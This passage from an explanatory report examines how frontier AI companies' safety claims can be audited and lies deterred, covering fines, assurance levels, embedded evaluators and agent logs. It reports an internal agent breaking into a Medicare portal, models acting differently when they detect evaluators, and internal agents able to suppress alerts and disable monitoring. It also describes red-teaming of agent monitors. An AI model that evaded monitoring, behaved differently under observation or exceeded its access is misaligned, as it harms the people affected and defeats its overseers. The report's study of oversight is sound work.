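The assumed gain of $50 million may be far too low, since a company with a turnover of $20 billion takes in about $55 million a day. If lying let that company release a model early enough to earn an extra $500 million, even the maximum EU fine would deter it only if the chance of detection were above 83 per cent.

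In its lawsuit, California instead asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, plus any profits OpenAI made from the alleged misconduct. If a court found that each of the two named defendants committed one violation in each of 80 incidents, the penalties would total $400,000. Reaching $50 million would take 20,000 violations, which is possible if the court counts each person misled by a statement as a separate violation.

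Bonta is also asking for an injunction, a court order to change how OpenAI operates, which could matter more than the money. Suppose an order delays a release and costs the company $200 million. Together with the $1 million penalty, that would deter a lie that gains the company $50 million if the chance of detection were above about 25 per cent. Damage to a company's reputation also deters lying, but only if the public hears about the lie. Under SB 53 only officials receive the incident reports, so customers might not hear about it.

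Whistleblowers raise the chance of detection. If ten employees know that a report is false, and each independently has a 3 per cent chance of telling the authorities, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or 26 per cent. In this example, that is just enough to make lying unprofitable. If the company frightens its staff so that each has only a 1 per cent chance of speaking up, the figure falls to 10 per cent and lying becomes profitable again. California alleges that OpenAI discouraged employees from raising safety concerns.

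### Four levels of assurance

The chance of detection also depends on how much auditors can see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit justifies.

| Level | What auditors take on trust | What access they need | Time and rough cost | Feasible when, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
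| AAL-1, limited | Most of what the company tells them | Use of several versions of a model, including with safety filters off, and a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | That the parts they sample are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving them | Some of the model's internals, samples of logs, records of computing and decisions, interviews | Months; $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
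| AAL-3, high | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Everything inside every model, continuous monitoring, and authority to examine any decision | Several years; several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027, with heavy investment |
| AAL-4, very high | Very little, such as the soundness of well-studied encryption | All of the above, plus checks on the chips and unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027, with heavy investment |

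Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The cost estimates are very uncertain, but $1 million for an audit would be only 0.005 per cent of a $20 billion turnover, so expense is a poor reason for a large developer to refuse one.

The two lower levels are better at finding mistakes and negligence than deliberate deception. An AAL-2 audit repeats a sample of the developer's own tests, so it can catch a developer that has published only its best results. But it would probably miss a model that the developer trained in secret and kept out of the records the auditors sample.

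An audit can also reach a correct conclusion about one model and give people the wrong impression of the company. Brundage and colleagues call one version of this "portfolio blindness". The agent that broke into the Medicare portal was internal and lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so an AAL-1 audit of a public model would not have covered it.

The top two levels aren't feasible yet, mainly because they require a reliable account of all the company's computing. Suppose a developer owns 100,000 chips and can account for 97,000. The other 3,000 may have been idle or broken, but at the speeds assumed earlier, they could also have trained a model using 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the EU's threshold, in 87 days. Auditors would need records that the company can't forge, and the tools for producing them are immature. AAL-4 also requires proof that nobody has tampered with the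 chips, which may involve destroying some of them to look inside.

Secrecy is another obstacle. Auditors want to run tests that the developer hasn't seen, and the developer doesn't want them to get a copy of its model. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried a system that keeps both the tests and the model secret, but only with small models that aren't in commercial use.

Several contributors to the proposal work for organisations that test AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in more auditing. That is a reason to examine their recommendations carefully, though the contributors are frank about how little the lower levels can detect.

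Developers can make all four levels easier by reporting things that an auditor can check. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers disclose how long models work inside the company without human direction, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. If a developer reports that experts review 95 per cent of changes, an auditor who draws 200 changes at random should find about ten that no expert reviewed, and the report is almost certainly wrong if the auditor finds 40.

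### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies slow down and that outside evaluators work inside them to confirm that they do. Krywko describes the terms in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* At Anthropic, the evaluators would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and could publish their findings. The company could remove passages that were proprietary, legally privileged or sensitive for security, but not findings just because they were unfavourable.

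The main advantage of embedded evaluators is that they can ask questions. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors with a million documents are no better off than auditors with none, and that they mostly need access to people. An embedded evaluator could ask an engineer why an alarm went unanswered, and might hear about an incident before the company has decided whether to report it.

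But Chiodo also thinks Amodei's proposal is naive. Evaluators who share an office and Friday drinks with the staff may find it hard to criticise people who have become their friends. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards calls the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture", and expects decisions about what to remove from the report to be political and commercial. One remedy would be for a second outside body to read the full report and rule on each deletion. Another would be to rotate evaluators, though Gujarat limited auditors to three years at a plant and its old audits were still unreliable.

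The models themselves may behave differently around evaluators. Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, gave models the same tasks but varied who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers to people who seemed to work for AI companies. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the user, but newer models' reasoning does not. Chiodo proposes sampling what a model does when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that sampling ordinary use can't reveal a problem before it occurs.

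A short visit can still be productive. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. He found several new weaknesses, and didn't have to catch anyone lying to do so because he was looking for flaws in the monitoring.

### Who would pay

In Gujarat, false reports fell when auditors were assigned at random and paid from a central fund, and other engineers repeated their readings. Brundage and colleagues require payment from someone other than the audited company only at AAL-3. At AAL-2, they ask for auditors to have several sources of income and for people to wait before moving between auditors and developers.

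Having several clients does less to protect an auditor's independence when few developers buy audits. If five developers buy nearly all of them, an auditor that works equally for each gets a fifth of its income from each. It may also worry that a harsh report on one will deter the other four from hiring it. If the five paid into a common fund, and the fund chose the auditor, no developer could reward a lenient auditor.

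Brundage and colleagues also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the non-profit board that oversees the auditors of US public companies. The new body could withdraw accreditation from auditors who do poor work. To identify them, it would have to repeat some audits. This is harder than measuring a chimney's emissions twice, because a model may have changed since the first audit and two honest teams may get different scores.

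Developers have begun to accept outside audits in principle. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that in September OpenAI supported the FRONTIER Act's provision for independent audits, the first time it had backed a federal requirement of this kind.

### When an untouched log isn't enough

Auditors of AI agents will rely heavily on the agents' logs. A developer can make a log *tamper-evident*, so that nobody can change an entry without leaving a trace. For example, each entry can include a short code calculated from the entry before it, so that changing one entry makes the later codes wrong.

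Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, argues that even a perfect log of this kind may not settle the question a court or regulator has to decide. One of his examples involves two AI agents in the same organisation. The first may read confidential papers about a deal, and the second may send messages to traders. The law forbids the traders to receive information from the papers. Suppose the log has two entries:

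- At 10:02 the first agent read a file.
- At 10:07 the second agent sent a message to the trading desk.

Each action was allowed. The message may have passed on the file's contents, or it may have been about a broken printer. The log is the same in both cases, so an auditor cannot tell from the log alone which one happened.

Janssen concludes that the record must also show the legal category of each item and how the events were related. Here, that means showing, for example, that the file was confidential, that the traders were on the wrong side of the barrier, and whether the message drew on the file. More entries of the original kind wouldn't supply this information. Without the categories, an investigator can trace the information but can't tell whether it was protected. Without the relation, the investigator knows the file was protected but not whether anyone passed on its contents.

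He applies the same reasoning to whether protected data left a controlled system, whether a human had the authority and time to step in, and whether an agent still had valid permission when it acted. He leaves out questions about general patterns, such as whether a system is fair.

Janssen acknowledges that a record meeting both conditions is legible but not necessarily true, because a company could label a confidential file as public. He has planned an experiment in which experts would try to settle cases using plain logs, logs with relations, and logs with both relations and categories, but he reports no results. He accepts that his point would be trivial if companies' records already contained the relations and categories. Investigators can also fill some gaps with emails and interviews, as Australia's parliament did when it questioned Kwon.

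A log can also be incomplete even if no one has altered it. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The codes linking the entries would reveal a changed entry, but not an event the log never recorded.

In the Medicare case, a log of the agent's requests could show that it read certain files on 19 June. To decide whether the agent broke the law, an investigator would also need to know which files were non-public and whether anyone had given it permission. The investigator would need a record of when an employee first understood the break-in to decide whether OpenAI reported it late. The released documents show that the security team had written it up by 12 August, but someone may have known earlier.
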